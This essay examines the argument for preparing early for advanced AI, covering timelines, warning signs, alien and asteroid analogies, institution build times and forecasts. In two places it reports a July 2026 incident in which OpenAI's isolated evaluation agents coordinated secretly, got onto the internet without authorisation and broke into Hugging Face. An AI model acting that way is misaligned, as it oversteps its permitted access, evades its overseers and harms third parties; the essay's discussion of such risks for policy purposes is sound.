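# Timelines and warning signs in the case for preparing early for advanced AI

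## The argument for early preparation and its premises

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts in virtually every field. The case for early preparation is that governments, companies and researchers should build rules, institutions and technical safeguards for such systems before they exist, without waiting for proof that they are close. The usual argument is that powerful AI is coming, preparing for it takes years, and nobody can rely on a clear warning, so the work should start now.

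Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a prominent recent version of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of machine learning, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and years of advances arrive within months. They argue that ordinary policymaking could not keep up, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. One of the authors, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, also wrote in a separate post that he was concerned no one was prepared, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

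MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from the same prospect and draw up a longer list of problems, among them new weapons, seizures of power, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. An older version had a narrower target. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, was answering people who thought AGI so distant that nobody could yet do useful work on its safety, and he borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with aliens due to land in thirty years. At the cautious end, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, endorse no forecast at all and still recommend that US agencies plan for an early arrival among other cases. (Theirs is a RAND study whose text language models drafted, with RAND researchers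 directing, checking and revising it.)

### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI is likely to exist within a period that matters for planning.
2. Useful preparation takes longer than the warning that would be left.
3. The signs may fail to appear, or people may fail to recognise them or to act on them.
4. Some preparation done now is worth its cost.

Therefore preparation should begin now.

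The conclusion depends on premise 1, since otherwise there is nothing to prepare for soon, and on premise 4, since otherwise there is nothing worth doing. Premises 2 and 3 are closer to alternatives, because a short warning is a reason to start early, and so is a long warning that people would waste. Anyone arguing that waiting is safe has to show both that there would be enough time and that people would use it.

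Evidence for premise 1 comes from timelines. A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI will exist, and much of the disagreement is about the stated level. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models built on computing trends give central estimates in the 2030s. Individual forecasters also revise their estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

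Premise 1 can hold even if all of these dates are wrong. It requires only a substantial probability that advanced AI will arrive within the planning period, and it can be weakened further. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it improbable, because it is plausible and would be grave. But a less likely event justifies less spending on preparation, so a weaker premise 1 requires a stronger premise 4.

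If premise 1 is false, the argument no longer supports urgent action. Somebody who is confident that advanced AI is a century away has no reason to want emergency legislation this year. But there can still be a case for starting early, because what counts as "a period that matters" depends on how long the preparation takes. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay did not expect anyone to find a satisfactory method for giving AI human values within fifty years, and concluded that serious work should start now even if superhuman AI were certainly a hundred years off.

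Premise 1 can also weaken the case for some measures if timelines are very short. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, so it might arrive before much of the institutional preparation they describe is finished. They treat this as an argument for urgency. That is true for a measure that can be finished in a year, but if a treaty needs ten years, it is a reason to do something else instead. The case for any particular measure is strongest when advanced AI will arrive late enough for the work to be finished but too soon for it to be put off.

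Premise 2 is that response delay and build time together are longer than the time between a usable sign and the arrival of advanced AI. Response delay is the time between a sign appearing and a decision to act on it. Build time is the time between deciding to create an institution or rule and having it work. A town that floods may argue for two years about a flood wall and then spend five years building it, which leaves it without a wall for seven years.

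The general reason for believing this is that AI advances faster than governments can legislate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote out AI crisis scenarios, listed things a government might need to do in them, and judged whether it could do each one in time without having prepared. In the vast majority of cases they judged that it could not.

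The pilot was small. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, rated each at most twice, and supplied the ratings itself. It also preferred the more severe scenario where several would have fitted, and by its own account the resulting set suits a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. This biases the exercise towards finding too little time. The variation between threats seems more informative than the headline result. The team thought existing institutions could deploy several of the capabilities against AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks at short notice, but it found much less to draw on for loss of control over AI systems or for a small group using AI to concentrate power. Premise 2 may well be true of some dangers and not others, a difference that the general statement "institutions are slow" leaves out.

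Without premise 2, the sensible policy is to watch and react, provided people respond to the signs. This is roughly the conclusion of the normal-technology view, which holds that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that ordinary means can govern it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) presents the historical support for this confidence, which is that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. It replies that this record shows institutions can improve, but not whether they will improve enough, or soon enough, in a given case. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether premise 2 is true.

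One can also accept premise 2 and try to lengthen the interval. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare, and his co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This does not fully avoid the problem of build time, because a deliberate slowdown needs legal powers, and probably agreements between countries, which also take time to establish.

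### Precursors, fire alarms and warning shots

Premise 3 is about signs, and the literature uses several words for them that are easy to run together.

A precursor is an observable development that tends to come before advanced AI, or before a disaster caused by it. Like a scorching smell from an electrical socket, it is evidence that an expert is likely to take seriously, but other people may not notice it or may attribute it to something else.

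Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting now is reasonable, so that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. He points out that an office fire bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms turn out to be false. People leave the building anyway, because once the bell rings nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AI will produce plenty of warning signs, but none that will make it common knowledge that acting is reasonable.

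A warning shot is an AI-caused incident, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act against a larger danger, much as a small kitchen fire could lead a family to buy an extinguisher. An incident still counts as a warning shot if no one acts on it.

Not all writers use the terms this way. The entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that raises concern and so lowers the risk of a worse one. It also notes that some writers treat "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for any warning sign. The milder definition is more useful for questions of timing, since few people would want to plan around a signal that is itself a global catastrophe.

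One event can fall under more than one heading. In July 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is a precursor if unauthorised cooperation among AI agents tends to come before a serious loss of control. The online essay *Warning shots* (2026) also counts it among the "less harmful warning shots". It was a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense only if it left people confident that everybody else now regarded action as reasonable.

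The three terms help separate the ways premise 3 could be true. A warning shot might never come. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not be the sort that makes clumsy mistakes first. Precursors might come in steps so small that no single one stands out, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call the "boiling the frog" problem. Or everybody might see the sign and do little. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) concludes that an incident followed by an adequate response may quite plausibly never happen, and that policymakers should not wait for one. There is also some evidence against the premise, though it is only one person's impression. *Warning shots* reports that more and more people have become concerned over more than 15 years, very quickly since the start of 2026, and suggests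 that attention may grow enough without a disaster.

If premise 3 is false, clear signs will appear and people will act on them at once. The response delay would then be almost zero, and the case for starting now would have to rest on build time alone. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore not really independent, because ignoring a sign for five years is the same as a five-year response delay, and ignoring it permanently means the delay never ends.

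### What kind of preparation

Premise 4 is easy to grant because it requires only that some preparation be worth its cost. Almost anyone can think of one such measure, but that doesn't show that a particular proposal meets the same standard. Mengesha and colleagues apply a "no-regret" test, on which a capability counts if it would help in many different futures and would not backfire. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. When the team counted only capabilities that would change the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the power to contain an AI system's deployment ranked first with 32%. These figures come from the same thin set of ratings, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, they illustrate how the measures easiest to justify in advance may not be the ones that matter most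 in a crisis.

Five kinds of preparation come up repeatedly, and the premises support them unequally.

A laboratory or a funder can begin technical research on AI safety and oversight without public alarm, so it matters little here whether society would recognise a warning sign. Premise 4 is the doubtful one for this research. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that some work is better left until AI can help with it, and give the example of searching for new drugs by hand shortly before AI transforms drug discovery. The same could be true of safety research, and Chan and colleagues accept that AI might accelerate it. But they also say that using AI reliably to oversee other AI is still an unsolved problem, which is a reason not to leave all of the research to later systems.

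Monitoring means measuring what AI systems can do and how far companies have automated their own research. Chan and colleagues want standardised reporting of such indicators to governments and outside auditors, because much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies. Doubt about premise 1 weakens the case for monitoring less than the case for other kinds of preparation, because monitoring is how people would find out which timeline is right. People who favour waiting for evidence need it at least as much as people who favour acting early.

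Premise 2 supports enacting legal powers early, such as authority to require safeguards or to pause particular work at a data centre, because statutes are slow to pass. It gives much less support to using those powers early. Sarma and colleagues class aggressive near-term safety requirements as a policy that makes sense only on short timelines, while support for displaced workers can wait for observed effects on jobs. They add that the benefit systems and retraining capacity behind that support still take years of legislative and administrative work. Even an unused power carries risks, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted one could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

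Standing bodies are permanent organisations with staff, procedures and a known duty to respond. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) looks at nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, where countries built up trust and common procedures over decades, often in response to a disaster. Mengesha argues that AI governance would have to develop the same capacity before a disaster happens. He says this tends not to happen because the benefits are spread over everybody, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep spare capacity idle. Premise 3 matters most for this kind of preparation, because the people involved should have talked to each other before a crisis begins.

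International agreements can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent help would speed the process up dramatically. They also give an argument for starting early that does not depend on premises 2 or 3. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will reach superintelligence first, both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that follow to a 20% chance of having everything. They would need to agree before either side wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. But the winner would also have no reason to keep its promise, so an early agreement would be worth having only if it could still be enforced against the winner.

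## Stories of a powerful arrival announced in advance

People who argue for early preparation often do so by telling a story. In the best-known one, an alien civilisation writes to say that it is on its way, and humanity does nothing. Stories like this are arrival analogies, which compare advanced AI to something powerful from outside whose coming has been announced. They argue that we would prepare for the aliens, and that we should prepare for advanced AI too because it resembles them in the ways that matter. Most of the dispute is about whether it does resemble them in those ways.

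### The alien message

The story reached a wide audience in spring 2014 through an opinion article by three physicists and a computer scientist. In *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) asked readers to suppose that a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would probably not answer "call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but that it was treating AI in much the same way. The passage is nearly the same in a slightly earlier version, reproduced in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, except that the aliens send a text message.

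In The Independent, the four scientists complained that little serious research on the risks was being done outside four non-profit institutes, which they named, and they told readers to ask themselves what they could do now. They did not ask for a regulator, law or treaty to deal with superhuman AI. The only treaty in the article would ban autonomous weapons, and they reported it as other people's proposal. A Cambridge notice by Moss (2014) described the article as a call for more research and mentioned that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes. So the story began partly as an appeal to expand a small field with which most of the four scientists had ties.

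Two years later the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris took the story to a much larger audience in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), a TED talk with more than six million views. He credited the story to Russell and said the aliens would arrive in 50 years. He chose that figure to answer researchers who said that dangerous AI was 50 or 100 years away, accepting their date and asking why anyone found it reassuring. He also went further than the 2014 article by calling for "something like a Manhattan Project" to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI in line with human interests. This was still a call for research, but on the scale of a wartime state programme and partly about how states treat each other.

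Yudkowsky's thirty-year version from 2017 was again about technical safety research. Russell then retold the story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Time recounts it, the aliens send an email, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and get an automatic answer that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Nobody reads the message in this version, whereas in 2014 humanity read it and shrugged. In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson takes the core of the book to be the modest claim that there is still a lot of time and that a few people should look into the problem.

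Writers seem to have started using the story to argue for laws and institutions later. In early 2022 a writer for Big Think suggested picturing advanced AI as a fleet of ships that will intercept Earth in 20 or 30 years, and said that for him the resulting urgency meant pushing for regulation. By 2023 Russell was judging humanity's answer to the aliens by what governments did. He told Time that an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, which he and more than 30,000 others signed, had made governments receptive, and that at the end of March "humanity returned to the office". Quoting the 2014 article in support of a new AI agency therefore uses Hawking's authority for something he and his co-authors did not ask for.

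### Sparrows, an asteroid, a country and a century

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, with a fable about sparrows. Tired of building nests, they decide that an owl would be a useful servant and set out to find an owl egg or chick. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that taming can wait. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished after a few sparrows stay behind to work on taming and discover that it is very hard without an owl to practise on.

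An important difference from the alien message is that the sparrows choose to fetch the owl and could stay at home instead. The fable favours learning to tame an owl before bringing one home, but that work may not get far without an owl to tame.

Tegmark, one of the 2014 authors, later chose an asteroid. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asks the reader to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an incoming rock at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He matches this to a survey in which, he says, half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds. The asteroid brings in probability, which the alien message left out. It also raises doubts about whether people would get ready even for an announced disaster. In *Don't Look Up*, the film that Tegmark builds his article around, scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet-like threat and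 lose out to lobbyists, politics and celebrity gossip. (The film is satire, so it is evidence of what scientists fear about the public and not much else.)

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supposes that 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls them a "country of geniuses" who would work far faster than human beings, and he asks the reader to assess the situation as the national security adviser of a major state. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports his verdict that this could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Unlike the earlier stories, this one includes an official whose job is to respond and who has the powers of a state to do it with. Amodei says that the analogy is imperfect, since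 the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario with no visitor, in which the discoveries, inventions and political ideas of 1925 to 2025 all arrive in the ten years after 1925. In that compressed decade, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy wrote after the real crisis that if the US government had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

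MacAskill and Moorhouse think human thought and official timetables would not speed up along with technology, so the same history would not simply run faster. In a second version of their story, technology moves at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. As a real example, they cite the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice.

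They also argue that a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, their combined growth rate should jump. They want people to start now on designing institutions for new areas of government, among other things. They also want data centres and chip production spread across several democratic countries so that no one party can seize control.

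These stories take different things for granted, and the last row of the table gives the position for advanced AI itself.

| Story | Certain to come? | Date known? | Outside origin? | Intentions | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien message | Yes | Roughly, in decades | Yes | Not stated | Not considered |
| Sparrows and owl | No, the search could fail | No | Outside the flock, but the sparrows fetch it | Unknown | Yes, by not fetching it |
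| Asteroid | No, the danger is a probability | Not given | Yes | None | Yes, by deflecting it |
| Country of geniuses | Yes | About 2027 | Unexplained, it "materialises" | Anything from obedient to alien | Not its appearance, perhaps its effects |
| Century in a decade | Yes, within the story | 1925 in the historical version | No | None, as there is no single agent | Not considered |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | No | No, people build it | Partly up to the builders | Disputed |

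### AI has builders

Stories that compare AI to arriving aliens assume that AI will come, which is one of the things in dispute. Unlike aliens' ships, people build AI and could, at least in principle, decide not to. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,500 colleges and universities use. Time jokes that he therefore spent the first half of his career "hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens", a role that nobody has in the alien story itself.

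Harris defends the assumption of inevitability by saying that "there's no brake to pull", because intelligence is so valuable that only something on the scale of a nuclear war or a global pandemic could make people stop improving their machines for good. At most, this shows that people will not give up better computers. They might still refrain from using them in a particular way, such as training a system to redesign itself. The Big Think article, which describes AI as an alien that will be "born right here on earth" in a well-funded laboratory, goes further and claims that no innovation has ever been contained. But states have agreed to ban blinding laser weapons and antipersonnel mines. These are weak precedents, since neither weapon offered anything like the money and power that people expect from AI, but they do disprove the article's claim. A guest on The World's *Nobel laureates sound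 the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise rejected the idea that any profitable technology is bound to be built, and said that now was the time to put safeguards in place because superintelligence did not exist yet.

Tegmark's article shows the limits of comparing AI to an asteroid. He keeps up the comparison through a dozen bad excuses, but when he gets to "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" he switches to a cliff that humanity is racing towards and could still turn away from. He also wants AI companies to accept a six-month pause on training the largest models, but an asteroid cannot be paused. Some of the excuses he lists, such as "it's valuable" and "let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", are ordinary motives for building AI, but almost nobody would have them about a real asteroid, which is one reason that cooperation on asteroids is easier.

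There is a fairly good reply to this. A health minister in a small country has no say in what a laboratory in San Francisco trains, so for her AI does arrive from outside. Even the head of a leading laboratory may feel the same way if he expects his rivals to carry on without him. As Tegmark puts it, "No player can pause alone." Each party can therefore be nearly right to say it can't stop AI, even though all of them together could.

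The case for early preparation needs only a substantial probability that advanced AI is coming, so the builder objection does not defeat it. But the objection does mean that preparation should include measures that someone starting from the alien story would probably leave out. People facing an alien fleet would build shelters and weapons, while people building advanced AI could also prepare ways of stopping together, such as legal powers to halt a training run and methods of checking that other countries have halted theirs.

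### Nobody reliable has given a date

A message from aliens would be unusually good evidence of when they will arrive, because the senders choose the date. AI forecasters don't choose when advanced AI arrives, and the date in the story has changed with the opinions of the people telling it. Counting from the year each version was told, the aliens arrive in 2066 in Harris's version, between 2049 and 2069 in Russell's, and between 2042 and 2052 in Big Think's. In Amodei's version, geniuses appear in about 2027.

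Russell did not believe the timetable in his own email. In passages that Hanson quotes from the same book, Russell calls the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and estimates that it will take about eighty years, which is more conservative than a typical AI researcher's estimate. Amodei seems to believe his own date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as thinking there may be AI "more capable than everyone" within one to two years. He knows the technology better than nearly anyone, but he also runs a company that gains when investors believe him, which is a reason to check his forecast against other evidence but not to ignore it.

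Harris replies that the date doesn't matter. He calls the appeal to a long time horizon "a total non sequitur", because we have no idea how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. He is right that "it is far away" doesn't imply "we can wait", but his conclusion depends entirely on our not knowing how long the preparation takes. If somebody showed that ten years of work would be enough, a reliable date fifty years away would be an excellent reason to work on other things first.

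Not knowing the arrival date also changes how planners should prepare. If a fleet were due in exactly fifty years, they could spend ten years on telescopes, twenty on engineering and the rest on drills. Without a date, they need to choose measures that would help whether the fleet came soon or much later, and revise their plans as forecasts change. This arguably makes some early work more urgent, because the fleet could arrive soon.

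The alien message is also an odd illustration of premise 3, about missing or ignored signs. A public announcement from space would be nearly a perfect fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, since everybody would know that everybody else had heard it. Advanced AI has no equivalent, so the story includes a clearer warning than the people who tell it usually expect. Russell's out-of-office version fits better because nobody reads the email.

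Tegmark's asteroid story presents uncertainty more honestly, but its two 10% figures rest on different kinds of evidence. Astronomers would calculate theirs from repeated measurements of one object and undisputed laws of motion, as they do for real asteroids, while AI researchers are giving opinions about a machine that does not exist yet. One could reasonably act on both figures, though with much less confidence in the second. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) makes the sceptical point in its subtitle that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen. This applies to every story in the table, since a vivid story can help people take a possibility seriously but does not make it more probable.

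### There may be no landing day

Unlike the aliens, who are absent until they land, AI already exists in weaker forms and may keep improving gradually, with no single day when it clearly arrives. Some people conclude that society can adjust as it goes, which the normal-technology view would also suggest.

Gradual change does remove one of the sparrows' problems, which was having to work out how to tame an owl without one to study. Researchers can already study less advanced AI systems of several sizes. Safety research should therefore be more productive now than it was in 2014, but the same reasoning also supports waiting, because research may be more productive still in three years. Whether it is worth waiting depends on whether today's systems resemble later ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over, which nobody can determine from an arrival story.

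In the passages Hanson quotes, Russell also says that superintelligent AI in some form could come quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough is missing. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a gradual arrival need not be slow, which seems to me the more useful answer because it does not depend on a breakthrough.

 

In early 2023, the best models did little better than random guessing on a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. About two years later, the best models outscored people who had doctorates in those subjects or were studying for them. No single day marked the change, but two years is still less time than many legislatures need to pass a major law. However, scores on exam-style questions are weak evidence of how fast AI will change hospitals or armies, which is the speed that matters most for institutions.

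The compressed century is the only one of the stories to which this objection doesn't apply, because it has no arrival date. It depends instead on the claim that AI will speed up research tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Critics have their own comparison. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like "worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In an earlier interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he had explained that overpopulation might be a pressing issue on Mars in hundreds of years, but that it was not productive to work on it now.

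Ng was talking about machines that turn on people, but his opponents tend to quote him as saying something broader. In Harris's talk the remark is about "AI safety", and in Tegmark's article it is about AI in general. Ng took other effects of AI seriously. At the same conference he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. He also didn't object to committees on killer robots, though he didn't want to sit on one.

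Ng spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but few forecasters would now put advanced AI so far off. In 2023, Tegmark was already citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had cut his estimate from between 20 and 50 years to 20 years or less. Ng also said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which was a more reasonable claim at the time. Researchers now have real misbehaviour to study, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, although that incident was far from a threat to humanity.

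Ng also made an argument about resources, which does not depend on his timeline. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he worried that fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom" when they should be dealing with problems such as job losses. Tegmark answers such complaints by saying that nobody would refuse to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. That reply works only for people who already believe the danger from AI is coming. Ng thought it remote, so for him the question was how much to spend on it, and the answer has to come from premise 4, not from another story.

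### How the comparison affects the remedy

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI and what each tends to emphasise to policymakers. Calling AI an alien draws attention to its inhumanity, its incomprehensibility and the chance that it will deceive us. Calling it a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, emphasises races between states and the spread of the technology. Calling it "our creation" brings up something like the duties of parents. Maas thinks that each analogy suits some purposes better than others and that none is simply wrong, but that people get into trouble when they adopt one without noticing.

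Maas's historical example is "cyberspace". The American armed forces described the internet as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports his view that this helped to justify creating US Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the word contributed, since a country with valuable networks and online adversaries might have created such a command anyway.

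In a 2011 experiment described by Maas, participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The metaphor's effect was limited, since most of the second group still preferred law and order, though by a smaller majority.

The arrival stories fit that pattern. Amodei addresses a national security adviser, and according to a summary of his essay, his remedies include strict export controls on critical hardware. Export controls are a natural tool against a rival country, though he also wants legal limits on AI surveillance, which would restrain the adviser's own government. MacAskill and Moorhouse tell a story about speed and recommend doing slow institutional work early. The Big Think writer begins with an invasion fleet but ends by asking for rules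 on manipulative advertising technology and continued human involvement in automated decisions. Those may be good ideas, but they don't depend on the alien story.

One can apply the same test to a new proposal. If someone uses a story about an alien arrival to defend an emergency agency or a ban on chip exports, one can substitute the story of the sparrows and the owl and see whether the proposal still looks like the obvious response. An agency that can inspect laboratories passes easily, because the sparrows would want to know who was looking for owl eggs. A plan that only helps people cope after advanced AI arrives looks incomplete, because the sparrows could also have discussed whether to fetch the owl.

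## How much time remains and how long institutions take to build

The arrival stories give a date for the landing, but hardly any of the people who tell them estimate how long the preparations would take. Premise 2 depends on both figures because it compares the time left with the time useful work requires.

### Warning time and build time

Suppose a government wants an agency that can inspect AI data centres, and can either start today or wait for a sign. Write T for the years until advanced AI arrives, B for build time, R for response delay and W for the years between the sign and the arrival. Then:

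- Starting now works if T > B.
- Waiting for the sign works if W > R + B.

The second condition does not include T. Advanced AI could be a century away, and a government that waited would still fail if the warning sign came only a year before it. A long timeline therefore makes waiting safe only if the warning comes early or the institutions can be built quickly.

As an invented example, suppose the agency takes four years to build and the government takes one year to respond to a warning sign. Suppose also that advanced AI has a 25% chance of arriving in three years, a 50% chance of arriving in eight and a 25% chance of arriving in twenty. The table shows how many years from today the agency would be ready.

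| Arrival | Chance | Start now | Wait for a sign 2 years ahead | Wait for a sign 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 25% | Year 4, too late | Year 6, too late | Year 4 at best, too late |
| Year 8 | 50% | Year 4, in time | Year 11, too late | Year 7, in time |
| Year 20 | 25% | Year 4, in time | Year 23, too late | Year 19, in time |
| Chance of success | | 75% | 0% | 75% |

A sign that appears two years before arrival doesn't help, however far off arrival is. Waiting for a sign that appears six years before arrival succeeds as often as starting now, and if arrival is twenty years away, the government also spends nothing for the first fourteen years. If the six-year sign were perfectly reliable and had not yet appeared, the government could rule out the three-year case, and both policies would then succeed every time. Real planners don't know which sign they will get. If the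 two were equally likely, waiting would succeed 37.5% of the time, half as often as starting now.

A government that responds quickly to a warning sign can do as well as one that starts building now. If the sign comes four and a half years ahead, a government that takes a year to respond needs five years in total and always fails. If it cuts the delay to three months, perhaps by deciding beforehand who has the authority to act, it needs four and a quarter years and succeeds 75% of the time, the same rate as starting now.

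Building part of the agency early also works. If the government finishes slightly more than three of the four years' work now and then stops, less than one year of building remains, so even the two-year sign is early enough. Somebody who thinks a full agency is premature may therefore still want its inspectors trained and its equipment tested now.

### When advanced AI might arrive

T is the quantity that people argue about most. The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gives Kokotajlo's median for this as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029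 and early 2032. Before that, Kokotajlo had been pushing his forecast later, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. An agency that tied its schedule to his median would have lost more than a year in the three months before the April update.

In August the AI Futures Project said its timelines had become slightly shorter again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a November 2026 update, but the project's own list of posts does not include it. The August update is the latest on that list, so it is safer to rely on.

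The August update includes a simple calculation of when an automated coder might arrive. It starts from "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2x, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of roughly May 2028.

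The projected date for the automated coder depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. From there, the extra speed must double almost nine times, which moves the date to spring 2030. If uplift started at 2x and the extra speed doubled once a year, the date would be late 2030. If growth stalled, the automated coder might not arrive at all.

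The evidence for the growth rate is fairly weak. It comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The first figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean, so the two are not strictly comparable. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the effect. They reply that a constant bias would not create a trend, but the bias may have changed between the surveys.

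They tried two other methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they might have favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought. Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

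Other forecasts are much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus had dates of August 2028 and October 2032 for two kinds of general AI. The table also includes the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

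| Forecast | What has to be possible | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
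| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |

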